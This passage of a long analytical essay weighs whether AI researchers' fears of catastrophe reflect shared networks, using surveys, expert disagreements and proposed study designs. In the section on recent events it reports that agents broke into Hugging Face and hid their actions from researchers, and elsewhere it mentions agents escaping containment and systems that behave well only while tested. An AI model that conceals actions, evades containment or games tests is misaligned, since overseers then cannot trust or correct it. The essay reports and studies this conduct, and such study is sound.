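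Sceptics also influence each other. If five researchers compare fear of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, they are repeating one argument, Andrew Ng's. The most useful sceptic would be someone who had taken the case for AI risk seriously, spent a year or two trying to make the argument work, and given up. Such people are hard to find, partly because Open Philanthropy's surveys of how people entered the field went mostly to those who had stayed.

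## Do machine learning researchers outside the networks agree?

Surveys of the whole field reach thousands of researchers who were not recruited by a fellowship or campus group. Many give human extinction from AI a probability of around 5%, but few call it their greatest worry. A large minority think people exaggerate the danger. Some eminent members of that minority have heard the same arguments and seen the same evidence as Hinton and Bengio.

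### What researchers answered

The newest survey came out in November 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the participating AI researchers favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Sandle presents this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. That may be right, but researchers can also want a slowdown because of cyberattacks, lost jobs or the power of a few companies, without believing that AI might end humanity.

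Earlier, in the summer of 2024, a team at University College London had emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. Malicious use was the most common answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", with 10.6% of the answers, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Existential risk made up 3.4%.

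That figure slightly understates how many researchers share Hinton and Bengio's fear. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately, though one answer in the disempowerment category was about the "eventual disempowerment of humans", which most people in AI safety would call an existential risk. With that figure, the four categories add up to 10.4%, which is an upper limit because the team could put one answer in as many as three categories. So about nine researchers in ten named something else, but losing control of AI may be nearly as common a main worry as malicious use.

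Karanam, one of the team, drew a stronger conclusion in public, answering the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". A question about people's single greatest worry can't show that they are unconcerned about other threats. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and is certain that criminals will misuse AI can sensibly name misuse as the greatest worry and still be concerned about extinction.

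The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group focused on existential risk, which ran them in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 round it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. The main extinction question was how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who got this version of the question gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

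The gap between the median of 5% and the mean of 16.2% shows how widely the respondents disagree. Half of them gave 5% or less, so that half's average must lie between 0% and 5%. For the overall mean to reach 16.2%, the other half's average must lie between about 27% and 32%. Many researchers think the risk is close to zero and a good number think it is very large, so the median doesn't represent a shared opinion that the risk is 5%.

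Sam Bowman and colleagues surveyed language researchers in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the results for 327 members of the field's main professional association. Of these, 58% thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, was a concern, and 36% agreed that a catastrophe on the level of nuclear war was plausible. Someone could call such a catastrophe plausible whether they put the chance at 1% or 60%.

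| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 conference authors (17% of those asked) | Chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 48% gave at least 10% |
| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | 327 language researchers | Is a catastrophe on the level of nuclear war plausible? | 36% agreed |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors (15%) | Same as 2022 | 38% gave at least 10% |
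| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers (4%) | Single greatest worry | 3% named existential risk |

The 2022 and 2023 rounds came before and after ChatGPT's release, so comparing them gives a rough check on whether other researchers changed their minds as Hinton and Bengio did. Their timelines did shorten, with the combined forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moving from 2060 to 2047. But the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Part of that fall may come from a change in who took part, since the later round drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, but there is no sign of a rise.

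The typical researcher therefore saw the same systems as Bengio and, like him, came to expect powerful AI sooner, but did not become more alarmed. This fits Bengio's account, in which ChatGPT mainly changed his timetable. Most researchers either rejected the claim that nobody would know how to control powerful AI or hadn't thought much about it.

Other surveys show that many researchers are both worried and enthusiastic about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI would at least balance the risks. They also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% expected both large risks and large benefits, about twice the share among the public. A reporter may present someone who holds both views as an optimist or a pessimist, depending on which view the reporter asks about.

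### How far to trust the numbers

The wording of the question affects the answers more than it should. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% for two versions and 10% for the third, which asked about extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. That is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general.

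Researchers evidently don't have a worked-out probability ready. Mentioning a loss of control probably brings a particular story to mind, and a story feels more likely than an abstract possibility. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), these estimates have no standard method, and each one reflects a person's own assessment of several uncertain things. The 5% is a sign that many researchers don't dismiss the danger, but the exact number deserves no weight.

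The more familiar complaint is that response rates are low, which would exaggerate the field's concern if worried people were keener to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says that to limit this bias, her group paid respondents and described the topic in the 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress". It also reports that about 95% of those who answered the first question finished the survey. More people would have dropped out if sceptics had been leaving when they reached the questions on extinction.

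Some sceptics did skip the survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined because many took what he called an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll in which about 10% of non-respondents had reasons of this kind, though she doubts the true figure is that high.

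Boycotts by people like Dietterich can't have distorted the result much. Suppose 1,700 of the roughly 17,000 people who didn't reply stayed away because they think the risk is far below 5%, and the rest resemble the people who answered. Then about 46% of all the researchers invited would put the risk at 5% or more, instead of 50%. The main uncertainty is whether the other 15,000 do resemble the people who answered. But even if all of them would have answered zero, more than 1,000 published researchers put the risk at 5% or more, which refutes the old claim that nobody who works on AI is worried.

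Self-selection can distort results far more when people come to an event because of its topic. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer of about 50%, ten times the figure for researchers. The two groups differed in other ways, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys. Still, a poll of people at a safety workshop is not a reliable measure of the field's opinion.

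AI Impacts offers another argument that concerned people didn't produce the 5% figure. Respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of machines smarter than people also gave a median of 5%. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to have joined a survey to promote a view of it.

This is a good defence of the survey, but it makes the survey weaker evidence about AI. If people who can hardly remember thinking about the question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may be little more than a polite way to acknowledge a remote possibility. They might well have said 5% whether or not the danger was real. A researcher who has never examined the argument about control can add very little to the testimony of those who have, even if that researcher is independent of the networks.

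### Who asked the questions

Most of the surveys have authors with a side in the dispute. Grace acknowledges that her group's invitations listed affiliations that connect it with the AI safety community. Bowman appeared on Open Philanthropy's list of awards in the same year he helped survey language researchers. The University College London team leans the other way, presenting its 3% as "a corrective" to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks and citing Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues' study of the field's culture.

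These ties affect a survey less than they would affect one professor's testimony, because the authors don't supply the answers. But they do choose the questions. A group that worries about extinction asked for its probability and got a number that sounds frightening for an event of that size, while the number from a group that thinks extinction gets too much attention sounds trivial, because it asked for people's single greatest worry. Neither group was dishonest, and the two results are compatible, but anyone who hears only one of them will be misled.

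The two groups also criticise each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. AI Impacts replies that governments already act on guesses about the future, so it is better to ask well-informed people for theirs. It also points out that O'Donovan's team had a response rate less than a third of its own and left out about 20% of completed surveys. AI Impacts has the stronger case on sampling, but O'Donovan's team has a point about what the answers mean, given how easily a change of wording doubled the median.

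Interview studies draw on people even closer to the networks. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, of whom 25 accepted. They found ten of those 25 through recommendations from other participants or contacts made at MATS, the safety training programme. They also asked participants to suggest people who might disagree, but the result from this group can't be generalised to the field.

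The interviews are more useful for comparing academics with staff at the leading AI companies. The academics were more sceptical that AI would start to improve itself explosively. Company researchers may know something that academics don't, since they work with systems that outsiders haven't seen. They may also have joined those companies because they already expected AI to advance very fast. The same uncertainty affects any attempt to explain why some researchers worry more than others.

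### Does knowing the safety literature make people worry?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out how researchers who worry about an AI catastrophe differ from those who don't. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of such a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and got 111 responses.

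Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. The first two figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Holding both views is sensible, since a person can think that somebody ought to work on a danger and also that its publicists exaggerate it.

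Field found that respondents' opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to think that future systems won't have goals of their own and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Others saw AI as an agent that might escape human control, and expected advanced systems to develop drives to preserve themselves.

The people in the second cluster knew more of the vocabulary of AI safety. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Bostrom's and Hinton's argument about subgoals, and 63% of the sample had never heard of the term or knew only the name. Field also asked about "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that term well, 15% thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

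Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, the sceptics' opinions would count for less, because most of them would be rejecting a case they had never heard. But selection could also explain why sceptics are less familiar with the research. People who find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it, and those who read about it and are unconvinced have little reason to learn its jargon.

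Field's recruiting makes selection harder to rule out. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of whom had been through ERA, a Cambridge AI safety fellowship that also paid for the survey. A group this small can produce much of the apparent effect of knowledge. Imagine 100 respondents, 23 of whom know what scalable oversight means. Suppose nine of the 23 are safety researchers, and none of the nine trusts the off switch. If the other 14 trust it as often as people who don't know the term, which is 41% of the time, about six of the 23 will trust it, or 25%. This would explain more than half of the gap between that 41% and the 15% found among people who know the term, without anyone having learned anything from the literature.

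The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was also fairly weak, at −0.23. Squaring that shows that differences in familiarity account for around 5% of the variation in opinion. The AI Impacts result is consistent with this, since people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as the whole sample.

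A sceptic could also reverse Field's argument. The most worried respondents knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, such as the statistical models in graduate textbooks. By the same reasoning, their fear might come from unfamiliarity with how AI systems work. Field doesn't draw that conclusion, and shouldn't, because the difference was small and safety researchers have other subjects to study. But anyone who accepts Field's explanation ought to consider this one too.

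Vocabulary is an imperfect test of understanding. In the sample, 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, but far fewer knew the name for that idea. Some had presumably worked it out for themselves or seen it explained without the term. Field also asked about "coherent extrapolated volition", a term from a 2004 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Respondents who know it well have probably spent time among the rationalists or their writings, so Field was partly measuring contact with the networks.

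Field also ran an experiment in which each respondent read one randomly assigned short passage. Random assignment can separate the effect of learning about the risks from selection, because people don't choose what they read. The passages were Stuart Russell on the problem of controlling AI, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Afterwards respondents were very slightly more worried, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

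This doesn't support the theory that researchers would worry if they knew the arguments, but it doesn't refute it either. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each passage, so Field could have detected only a large effect. And a five-minute reading is a poor substitute for the years Krueger spent arguing with Bengio. Nobody yet knows how much of the link between knowing the literature and fearing AI comes from persuasion.

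### LeCun and others who weren't persuaded

Field cites Yann LeCun as someone who thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero. Ignorance can't explain his position, since he shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has debated the subject with both of them in public, and saw the same language models at the same time.

LeCun expects machines to become more intelligent than people eventually, but he is optimistic for two main reasons. First, he has argued for years that language models can't reach human-level intelligence by growing larger, because they learn mostly from text and lack a working model of the physical world to plan with. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that pursues a different approach. Second, he thinks engineers will build advanced systems around objectives and guardrails that people specify, and will make them safe by gradual improvement,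 as they did with aircraft engines.

LeCun's point to Rothman that intelligence doesn't imply a desire to dominate is a good reply to people who assume it does, but it doesn't address Hinton's subgoals argument, which doesn't depend on such a desire. LeCun answers that argument by claiming that a machine designed with well-chosen objectives and firm limits wouldn't seek control even when control would be useful.

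The forecast once had wide support. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The forecast looks much weaker now. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that those companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The companies are approaching that point largely with systems developed from the language models that LeCun considers a dead end.

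Bengio cites incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment. These are weaker evidence against LeCun's claim about design than they appear, because LeCun has long said that language models are hard to control, which is one of his reasons for wanting to replace them. But the difficulty of controlling them matters little only if he is also right that they can't become very powerful. If he is wrong, companies may reach dangerous levels of ability before anyone has built the safer design he has in mind.

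Hinton has attributed his disagreement with LeCun partly to a difference in intellectual modesty. In a 2023 post on X, he complained that by calling the risk tiny, LeCun gives great weight to his own opinion and almost none to those of many equally qualified experts. The complaint has some merit. Putting the risk at effectively zero requires near-certainty, which is hard to justify on either side when people with the same training and evidence disagree.

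But the principle also applies to Hinton, as he accepts. In 2024 he said that his own estimate of the risk was above 50%, and that he quotes 10% to 20% to take account of people he knows who disagree. His well-known figure is therefore already a kind of average that includes LeCun's scepticism. Lowering it because LeCun disagrees would count LeCun twice. It would also be a mistake to treat the figure as Hinton's own reading of the evidence, since his own estimate was higher.

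They also seem to disagree about what the models' fluency shows. Hinton took PaLM's explanation of a joke as proof of real understanding, whereas LeCun thinks fluent language is much easier to achieve than a cat's grasp of the physical world. Both men had the same evidence but judged it by different tests, which they had chosen long before 2023. Their years in the field don't settle which test is better.

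Richard Sutton, who did much to found reinforcement learning, the method by which machines learn from trial and error, rejects the alarm for a different reason. In a 2023 talk he argued that AI will eventually succeed humanity as the leading form of intelligence, and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. He evidently finds the event that frightens Hinton plausible, but he thinks it needn't be a tragedy.

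Sutton disagrees with the case for AI risk on a question of value, on which a lifetime of work on learning algorithms gives him no special authority. His refusal to sign the pause letter is not evidence against either of the factual claims in that case, that machines will surpass people and that people may lose control of them. If anything, he supports the first. Counting him simply as unworried in a survey would obscure this distinction.

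Dietterich, by contrast, objected to the way a group focused on existential risk framed its questions, and someone could make that objection whether they put the risk at 1% or 10%. Critics of AI safety sometimes count refusals like his as votes against the danger, just as its supporters count signatures as votes for it.

### Counting only the converts

Advocates who describe a scientific consensus usually list people who agree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at MIRI, bases its claim of "a broad consensus in the field" on the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement, on Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe, and on the 38% of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The last figure comes from a proper survey, but it means that 62% gave a lower chance. Concern is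 widespread, which is a good reason to take precautions, but the field is too divided to call this a consensus.

The 1,171 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* are impressive because the signatories work for the companies they want to be able to slow down, and people seldom sign against their employers' commercial interest without a reason. But readers can't tell what share of the staff saw the statement and declined to sign it. The signatories also requested tools that would make a slowdown possible, which is much milder than predicting disaster.

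Leaving out the experts who weren't persuaded can change the result a great deal. In the earlier example, two independent experts raised the probability of a claim from 10% to 50%. If a third expert of the same quality denies the claim, the probability drops to 33%, and if a fourth does too, it drops to 20%. Someone who cites Hinton and Bengio but leaves out LeCun is reporting 50% when the evidence supports something nearer to 33%. These numbers are illustrative. LeCun's denial should still count, though probably a little less than a neutral expert's, since he helped build the technology and has reason to hope it is harmless.

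Conversions are especially easy to overcount, because researchers who keep their views don't make news. In early 2023 most senior researchers were unworried, so far more of them could become worried than could stop worrying. Suppose that 90 of the 100 most eminent researchers were unworried and 10 were worried, and that each had a one in ten chance of switching for reasons unrelated to the truth. On average, nine would become worried and one would stop worrying. A newspaper could then run nine stories about pioneers who had become worried and one about a pioneer who had stopped, even though the evidence had favoured neither side.

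Hinton and Bengio have given reasons for changing their minds that other people can examine, but the number of converts can't show that those reasons are good. For that, a reader needs to know how many people with similar knowledge looked at the same evidence and didn't change their minds. The fairest way to find out is to choose experts by a rule that ignores their opinions. One such rule is to take the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, two of whom are worried. Another is to take researchers who have published at the leading conferences. The typical expert in that group thinks catastrophe is unlikely but possible, and has thought about it much less than any of the three winners.

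## Do academics with a shared background reach the same conclusions?

In 2026, Steinhardt, Krueger and Bowman don't agree with each other more than they agree with Hinton and Bengio. If the three had got their beliefs from the same networks, we would expect them to. Krueger wants governments to get rid of the chips that advanced AI runs on, while Bowman works for a company that depends on them. Krueger's demands are closer to Bengio's than to anything in Bowman's or Steinhardt's work.

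The comparison is uneven because Hinton, Bengio and Krueger campaign in public and often state their views. Bowman's home page lists his job, technical AI safety at Anthropic, but gives no forecast or policy position, and SCAI's profile of Steinhardt is similar. The table's entries for these two come mostly from their work, and a dash marks a question their work doesn't answer.

| | How likely and how near is catastrophe? | Can technical research solve the problem? | What should be done? |
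|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10% to 20% within a few decades | Possibly, with far more effort | Approve AI systems as regulators approve drugs |
| Bengio | Major risks within five to ten years | Yes, with a different kind of AI | Treaties; safety-minded staff should leave the leading companies |
| Krueger | More likely than not on the current path | Not in the foreseeable future | Indefinite international moratorium |
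| Steinhardt | – | Builds tools for inspecting AI | Runs an outside assessor |
| Bowman | In 2022, thought human-like ability plausible within a decade | Works on it at Anthropic | – |

### How likely, and how soon?

Krueger is the most pessimistic of the three who give estimates. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he told Mattila that superhuman AI will probably arrive within four years, and equally capable robots perhaps four years later. He gave the Canadian parliamentary committee an estimate of about five years for superintelligent AI.

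Hinton's figure is harder to compare with Krueger's because Hinton has given more than one. *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from MIRI (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), quotes him giving a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years, as well as a 2024 figure of above 50%, which doesn't account for the views of experts who disagree with him. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports him saying that experts are guessing at the odds. Whether he appears to agree with Krueger therefore depends on which statement is quoted.

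The two men may also be answering different questions. Krueger's estimate assumes that nobody changes course. Suppose the risk is 60% on the current path and 5% if governments intervene effectively, with a 75% chance that they will. The overall risk is then 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 5%, or about 19%, which is inside Hinton's range. Two people who agree completely about AI could therefore give estimates of 60% and 19% if only one of them included a guess about whether governments will intervene effectively.

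Bengio mostly avoids the problem by arguing that even a small chance of extinction is unacceptable. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports this argument and his five-to-ten-year estimate, from an interview first published in October 2025. Someone who would refuse a 1% risk of extinction has little reason to settle whether the true figure is 10% or 50%.

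Recent events have also made people's views more alike. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Hinton, as reported by Ma, the agents had instructions to exploit a software flaw, worked out how to collaborate, and conspired to hide their actions from researchers. Bengio cites the same kind of autonomous action as the main threat. Such a public event moves the views of insiders and outsiders in the same direction, so their views in 2026 are weak evidence of what anyone absorbed as a student in 2012.

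### Can technical research solve the problem?

Krueger told the parliamentary committee that none of the usual technical approaches is adequate. He said thousands of papers on interpretability had failed to explain how AI systems work, because developers grow these systems by deep learning rather than designing them piece by piece. Safety tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Alignment works only approximately, and he thinks even a small error could lead a superintelligent AI to take the resources people need to survive.

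Krueger makes a good point about tests. Testers can only try the situations they think of, and a system that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. But drug trials can't prove a drug completely safe either, and regulators still approve drugs whose risks are low enough. Krueger's objection is strongest for a system that could do irreversible harm the first time it fails outside a test, and much weaker for today's chatbots.

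Krueger doubts that a technical solution would be enough even if someone found one. He told Mattila that companies that let AI make their decisions will beat companies that don't, and that their owners will get richer by giving up control, until AI is also deciding how to spend the money. He complained that people in the AI safety community "think almost exclusively about the technical side of things". Even if he got his opinions from that community, he has since rejected a large part of what most of its members work on.

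Steinhardt has worked on interpretability and testing, two of the approaches that Krueger calls inadequate. He co-founded Transluce, which opened in October 2024 and publishes its tools for others to use. One tool, Monitor, lets people see and steer a language model's internal computations. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to embed Transluce as one of its outside assessors.

His disagreement with Krueger may be smaller than their jobs suggest. A person can inspect AI systems to catch some dangerous ones without believing that inspection could ever certify a superintelligence as safe, much as David Duvenaud backed alignment research that he expected to fail. Similarly, Bowman's job shows that he thinks technical safety research is worth doing, but not how likely he thinks it is to succeed.

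Bengio is far more hopeful than his former student. His non-profit, LawZero, aims to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but takes no action of its own. The design responds to the subgoals argument, which applies to systems that pursue goals. A system that only estimates what is true has no plan that a shutdown would disrupt, so it has no reason to resist one.

People can turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by asking it which action would work best, carrying that action out and asking again, much as AutoGPT did with a chatbot. So Scientist AI would be safe only if its owners stopped other people from using it this way, or if the system could recognise and refuse such requests.

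LawZero started with $30 million, enough for about 18 months of basic research. In September 2026 Canada and Germany awarded it CAN$300 million (US$216 million), according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). The next month, Bengio wrote in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), that he had "never been more confident" that people were on a path to AI they could control.

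Krueger told Mattila that the technical problems could be effectively unsolvable "for the kind of systems that we currently develop". Bengio might agree, since he founded LawZero to develop a different kind. They disagree about whether a safe alternative exists and whether anyone can build it before the dangerous kind becomes too powerful. LawZero's results will help answer those questions more than either man's biography does.

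Unlike Bengio's design, the AI Hinton hopes for could act in the world, but its main concern would be people's well-being. He gave the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one might decide to get rid of people, while a very intelligent one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide to have a better world to live in. But an AI can understand what people meant without caring about it, and Hinton says current systems mainly care about achieving whatever goal they are given. He told Kennedy that there were still "a lot of things we could do", and that people were putting far too little effort into them.

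### What should people do about AI development?

The five differ most over policy. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down. Krueger welcomed the idea but thought the plan was too limited and too slow. He wanted "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium" on the most advanced AI, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026) in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*.

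Krueger would enforce it by eliminating advanced chips, the factories that make them and the giant data centres that use them, leaving ordinary computers alone. Mattila objected that this would give governments extraordinary power over private business. Krueger answered that milder alternatives could require more surveillance. If the law required a human to approve every important decision, officials would have to watch what people did on their own computers, because anyone might be running an AI there. A few chip factories are easier to find. This is a reasonable argument about enforcement, but the policy would still fail if a major power secretly rebuilt the factories, and the world would lose whatever good the chips might have done.

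Krueger founded the non-profit Evitable, short for "not inevitable", to campaign for this. In *AI is not inevitable*, the post announcing it, he wrote that the barriers to stopping were "political, not technical". He had first tried working inside government, where he helped set up the UK's AI Safety Institute. He left in early 2024 after about six months, partly because he couldn't keep campaigning there and partly because he thought its tests gave false assurance.

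Hinton wants the law to require independent evaluators to test AI systems before companies release them. Krueger walked away from a version of this that had no legal force. Hinton told an interviewer that regulation should be like a car's steering wheel and not its brakes, and Huxiu reports that he thinks nobody will really stop AI, because it is too useful and too profitable. Kennedy counts him among those who want to slow AI down quickly, though he asked her whether to join a company like Anthropic or "just try and slow everything down anyway".

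Hinton's comparison with drugs has a weakness that he has partly pointed out. Drug makers try a new medicine on a small group before millions take it, and a regulator can withdraw it later. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on his Guardian interview, Hinton thinks people won't get a second chance if AI takes over. His plan suits the systems of the next year or two better than the kind he fears most, because a system that could take over can't have a small trial in the ordinary sense.

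If governments adopted the plan, they would need organisations like Transluce to do the testing. On this question Steinhardt, who had many student-era ties to the networks, is closer to Hinton, who had none, than to Krueger.

Bengio wants treaties and institutions like those for nuclear weapons, but he doesn't expect governments to regulate in time, so he asks in an open letter that researchers who put safety first leave the leading companies. He accepts that they have more information and resources there, but argues that safety work inside a company sometimes conflicts with its main goal of making the next model easier to ship, and that it isn't slowing the race enough. This is the sharpest disagreement among the five, because Bowman does the kind of work Bengio asks people to leave, though Bengio addressed his appeal to the whole industry and didn't name Bowman.

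### Who signed what

Joint papers and letters don't separate the two groups either. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in Science, proposed more safety research and stronger government oversight. Bengio, Hinton and Krueger were among its 25 authors, but Steinhardt and Bowman were not. Steinhardt and Bowman may have disagreed with it, but they also may not have been invited to contribute, whereas Krueger had known Bengio for a decade.

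Bengio signed the 2023 pause letter, but Hinton didn't. In 2025 both signed a statement opposing the development of superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. In October 2026 both signed the letter about containment standards.

A comparison in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* suggests that whether people sign a letter depends heavily on what it asks for. Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who supported the pause letter. Two months later, leaders of all the major AI companies signed the extinction statement, which described the danger without asking for any restriction. They were willing to endorse the alarming premise but not a demand that would have required them to give something up.

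Two statements from 2026 are less useful for comparing the five. *Pacing the Frontier* was for employees of the leading AI companies, so Bowman was probably the only one of the five who could sign it. *The MisAnthropic Statement* declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety organised it, and it had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). None of the five is among the 21 names at the top of the list, but any of them could be further down.

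The other names at the top are more informative, because they show that people in the same networks disagree about Anthropic and that people can sign the same sentence for opposite reasons. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, signed a public attack on Anthropic, which employs many people from the same circles. Guillaume Verdon, who is known online as Beff Jezos and wants AI to develop faster, also signed it, as did Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to fill in a survey because he thought its questions were too apocalyptic.

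### Did the networks leave a mark?

Five people are too few to show whether academics with a shared background reach the same conclusions. Even if the three professors had agreed with each other on everything and with the two pioneers on nothing, a random division of the five into groups of three and two would have matched that pattern one time in ten. The actual answers divide much less clearly, and the table is missing Steinhardt's answer to one of its three questions and Bowman's answer to another.

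The comparison includes all five because they worry that AI could escape human control, so their agreement on that point is no evidence of a common source. The test can only work on questions that weren't used to select them, such as what to do about AI, and their answers to those differ a good deal.

This counts against the claim that the networks impose a complete set of opinions. So does the funding, because the same few donors back, or were expected to back, people who want quite different things. LawZero's first donors included Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped to build Skype and has long funded work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy had also funded Steinhardt's laboratory. Krueger's fundraising page, Manifund's *Evitable a new public facing AI risk nonprofit*, lists the Future of Life Institute and the EA-backed Long-Term Future Fund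 among the donors he expected to support him.

But critics usually make the narrower claim that the networks supplied the basic fear, and disagreement about remedies does little to refute that. Two people brought up in the same church may disagree about baptism and still both have got their belief in God from their parents.

Current employers might explain the differences better than past influences do. Bengio, Krueger, Steinhardt and Bowman all work on what their own organisations provide. Bengio ends his case for leaving the big companies by saying that LawZero and similar groups lack time "and people like you", so his letter is partly a recruitment notice. Hinton is retired and has no organisation to promote.

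However, people also choose employers that suit their views. Krueger's opinions on alignment predate his new job at Evitable. Before Evitable existed, while he was still a professor at Cambridge, he doubted that alignment could be solved and thought people would have to agree not to build some systems.

Working for an AI company doesn't reliably make people optimistic either. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that an Anthropic safety researcher puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years above 10%. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, said the company was trying its best but wasn't clearly on track to solve alignment. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in 2026, described colleagues who stayed because they thought the race would go on without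 them. Bowman could hold almost any view of the danger and still have good reasons to work there.

### What a proper sample would need

A better study could include everyone who finished a machine learning doctorate at 20 large departments between 2012 and 2022 and now does research, whatever they think about AI risk. It would then cover people who encountered AI safety networks as students and lost interest, whom surveys of the AI safety field usually miss.

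The researchers would then record each person's early contact with the networks from dated documents, before asking for opinions. They would need people with and without such contact in each kind of workplace, to separate the influence of a student group from that of an employer. If 60% of those with early contact favoured a pause and 40% of the others did, the study would need nearly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical standard. Making the same comparison separately in universities, companies and non-profits would take about three times as many. There may not be 300 researchers with well-documented early contact, so the researchers might have to make a cruder comparison.

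Questions about the risk should be separate from questions about remedies. Each person would first say whether advanced AI is likely to escape control, how likely catastrophe is on the current path, and how likely it is given what governments may do. They would then answer questions about research and policy. If people get their beliefs from the networks, those with early contact should give more similar answers than comparable researchers without it. A difference only in the average answer could simply mean that people who were already worried had joined.

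Surveying the same researchers before and after they change jobs would help separate the effect of their employer from the effect of their background. If those who join AI companies become more hopeful about technical safety within a couple of years, while similar colleagues who stay at universities don't, the employer is probably responsible. If they were already more hopeful before they moved, they probably chose the employer because of their views.
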